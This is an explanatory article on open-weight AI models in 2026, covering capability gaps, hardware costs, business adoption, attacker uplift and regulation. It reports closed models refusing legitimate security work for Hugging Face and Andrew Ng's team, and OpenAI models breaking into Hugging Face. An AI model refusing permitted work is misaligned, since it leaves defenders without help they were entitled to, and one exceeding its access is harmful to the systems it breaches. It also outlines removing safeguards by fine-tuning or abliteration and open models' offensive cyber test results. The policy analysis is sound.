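| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | General capability | 177 days |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |

The gap between models also varies widely by kind of work, which a single number can't show. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line tasks, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on a scale like chess ratings, which means graders would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time.

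Performance in real use can differ from benchmark scores. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they do in users' own sessions, counting complaints and failed commands, for example. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models there but only 13th overall. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model was less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Developers may be tuning their open models to well-known benchmarks, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks its estimate could be too low.

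Unreleased models are the other reason. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but kept Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, for selected users. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a closed laboratory uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open model matches it four months after release, the open model is really seven months behind. Open-weight developers also hold models back, but Moonshot published K3's weights only 11 days after launching it.

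### Who can run Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The chips must hold all of this in fast memory because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. The table shows how many machines that takes, excluding the extra memory for the text the model is processing.

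| Machine | Memory | Number needed for 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 44 |
| Apple Mac Studio | 512 GB | 3 |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 3 |
| Server with eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 2 |
| Server with eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 1 |

One server with eight B300s is therefore enough. At the November price of $10.85 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $87 an hour, or $63,000 a month. The same money would buy 4.2 billion output tokens at K3's launch price of $15 per million. To match that, the server would have to produce about 1,600 tokens a second continuously. Few companies have that much steady work for one model, so most would pay less by buying access from a host.

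Three Mac Studios could barely hold the compressed weights. To generate each token, they would have to read 104 billion active parameters, or 52 gigabytes at half a byte each, which would take 43 milliseconds at 1.2 terabytes a second. This limits them to at most 23 tokens a second for one user, which is tolerable for a conversation but slow for an agent writing and testing a program.

In practice, cloud companies and specialised hosts can run K3, as can any business, university or government agency that owns or rents one recent AI server. Larger companies that want to sell access also need Moonshot's agreement under its licence. Anyone without that hardware has to buy access from a host, which can refuse a request or close an account much as the developer of a closed model can. But a customer cut off by one host can get the same model from another.

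More people can run smaller models. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that runs on a single server is ten index points below the leader, and the best that runs on a single GPU is 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier models of a year or less before. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, for example, fits easily on a gaming card because it takes up only about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter.

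Hardware is only part of the difficulty. In Mozilla's survey, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to the tools rather than the models. About a quarter of respondents named security or compliance as a challenge, and nearly as many named maintenance and the complexity of deployment. The developer of a closed model handles much of this work for its customers.

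### Businesses that switched

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. But they think newer models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Use of open-weight models has risen quickly. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that their share of tokens rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026 on a service from the software company Vercel that passes requests to many different models. In the same month, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Both services attract developers who like to switch between models, so the figures probably overstate the share in the wider market, where many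 companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The legal AI company Harvey shows why a business might switch. At the start of 2026, it spent about $50 on direct costs such as model fees for every $100 of revenue, a gross margin of about 50 per cent. Customers then began using its AI agents much more, and by June it was spending $150 for every $100 of revenue, a margin of minus 50 per cent. In August, Harvey released its own model, built by further training Kimi K3, and its margin became positive again. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) takes these figures from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

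Harvey also made other changes to how it used AI, so the new model may explain only part of the result. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus, a closed model, for its hardest tasks.

Abridge is also building a medical model on Nvidia's open weights, and Decagon, which makes customer service agents, sends 80 per cent of queries to its own models. None of these businesses had to pay for pretraining, which is the clearest way open weights spread the benefits of scarce compute.

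### People whom closed developers turned away

Some users need open models because closed ones block legitimate requests. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, its security team first asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the logs. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and reconstructed about 17,600 events, according to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. Running the model on its own hardware also kept stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

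Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who writes the newsletter's opening letter, had a similar experience when his team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do a routine check for security flaws in its own open-source program, OpenWorker. Both models refused part of the work, so the team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

Closed developers can handle some of these cases by checking who the customer is. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. But a company under attack needs help within hours, and a small company may never be admitted to such a programme.

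A customer can also lose access through no fault of its own. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government required a licence for any foreign national to use it, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone, as Ng recounts in The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*. It was back in use by July, but Ng writes that the episode prompted governments around the world, including American allies, to discuss how to secure AI that nobody else can turn off.

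Businesses have also had warnings that a model provider can cut off their access. OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought the company. Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf while building a rival product. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, cites the Windsurf case, though he has a commercial interest in doing so because Mistral sells open-weight models as an alternative.

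Open weights only partly solve this problem. A country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, provided it has the chips to run it. Most of those chips come from Nvidia, and the United States controls their export. A country that uses the model through a foreign host could still lose access overnight.

### What attackers gain

Publishing weights helps attackers for the same reasons. A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a developer permanently loses these options after an open release, because anyone may have a copy.

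Users can also remove the safeguards that are built into the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can undo this with a little more training. Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to remove it.

Testers often didn't need to go that far. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in CAISI's ten tests of developing an attack on a software flaw step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

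In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and its safeguards didn't stop any of the offensive tasks. K3 was less capable than the best closed models, though. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, it never produced an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target machine, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

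Three months later, Epoch AI reported a more worrying result. The Firefox browser's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but open models seem to be improving quickly at this kind of work.

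Low prices let attackers make many attempts. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three, but $85 would buy about 70 attempts with it.

All of these results come from tests, so they show what attackers could do with open models, not how often they use them.

### Would restricting open models help?

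Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that defenders gain more from open models than attackers do, because a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't replace its computer systems that fast. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has its own security team and GPUs and a small hospital has neither.

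AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. If the best closed model can find a certain kind of flaw today, defenders with access to it have perhaps four to seven months to look for such flaws before attackers get an open model that can do the same. Defenders benefit only if closed developers let them use their models for security work, which the developers refused to do for Hugging Face and Ng.

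Restrictions can also push users towards suppliers whose releases American regulators don't control. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, customers who wanted open models could still use Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, which had weaker safeguards than closed American models in CAISI's tests. Ng's team turned to Chinese models because two American ones had refused to help with legitimate work.

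The argument is convincing for a model like Beam, which scored far below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who wanted to misuse an open model already had a stronger one, so withholding Beam would have protected almost nobody. The argument is much less convincing for a model that would be the most capable open one, since no other supplier could immediately replace it. It also assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models. At least one may not always do so, since DeepSeek's new policy is to hold back models that exceed the strongest open one unless it can show they are safe.

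A developer can reduce the danger without keeping the model closed. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the training data for K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it skills it never learned. Users would have to teach it those skills, which takes suitable data and more compute. But ordinary programming skill is also useful for attacks, and K3.1 Pro is better at programming than K3.

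### What governments can check before release

Governments can use compute to find out about a powerful model before it is public. At the average speed of Beam's pretraining, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 10,000 GB300s for about 40 days. A cloud company that rents out such a cluster knows who is paying for it and can see roughly how heavily the chips are being used.

Some rules therefore apply only above a set amount of training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same threshold.

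A threshold that high misses the open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. Even the upper estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro's pretraining is less than a fifth of the threshold. The problem will get worse as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Lowering the threshold would cover more models, including many that pose little risk.

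Customer checks resemble the rules that require banks to identify their clients. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The November 2026 export rule gives suppliers another reason to identify their large customers, because they may need a licence to serve Chinese ones. Neither approach would reveal much about a company such as Meta, which trains in its own data centres, or about a Chinese developer that uses chips inside China.

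Once a model's weights are released, these methods become much less effective. Eight chips can run Kimi K3, so an attacker doesn't need 10,000 chips for 40 days. Eight is about 2 per cent of the number that would trigger the export rule, and renting them looks like any other small rental. A host can still monitor its customers, which matters because so few people can run the largest models themselves. But an attacker can choose a host that doesn't monitor, or run a smaller model on a gaming PC.

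A shutdown power would have the same weakness. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Meta could switch off its own copy of Muse Spark Open, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

Any useful review therefore has to happen before the weights are public. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models, but according to The Next Web, it covers only closed models so far. That leaves out open-weight models, for which early review matters most. It is unconfirmed whether the government formally exempted American open-weight models in August 2026 or simply hasn't included them.

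UK AISI and CAISI briefly reviewed Kimi K3 in the short time between its launch as a hosted service and the release of its weights, and published their results four days before the weights were due. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited their tests, and neither institute had the power to delay the release. Still, a gap between launching a service and publishing the weights places little burden on the developer and gives outsiders a chance to find serious problems.

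The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, normally requires companies that offer general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission. Beam's Apache licence should therefore qualify, but Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't.

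The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably over the threshold, since the estimate for its pretraining alone is 0.9 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is just under it.

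The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, which would stop the developer and law-abiding hosts from offering it there. The order wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.
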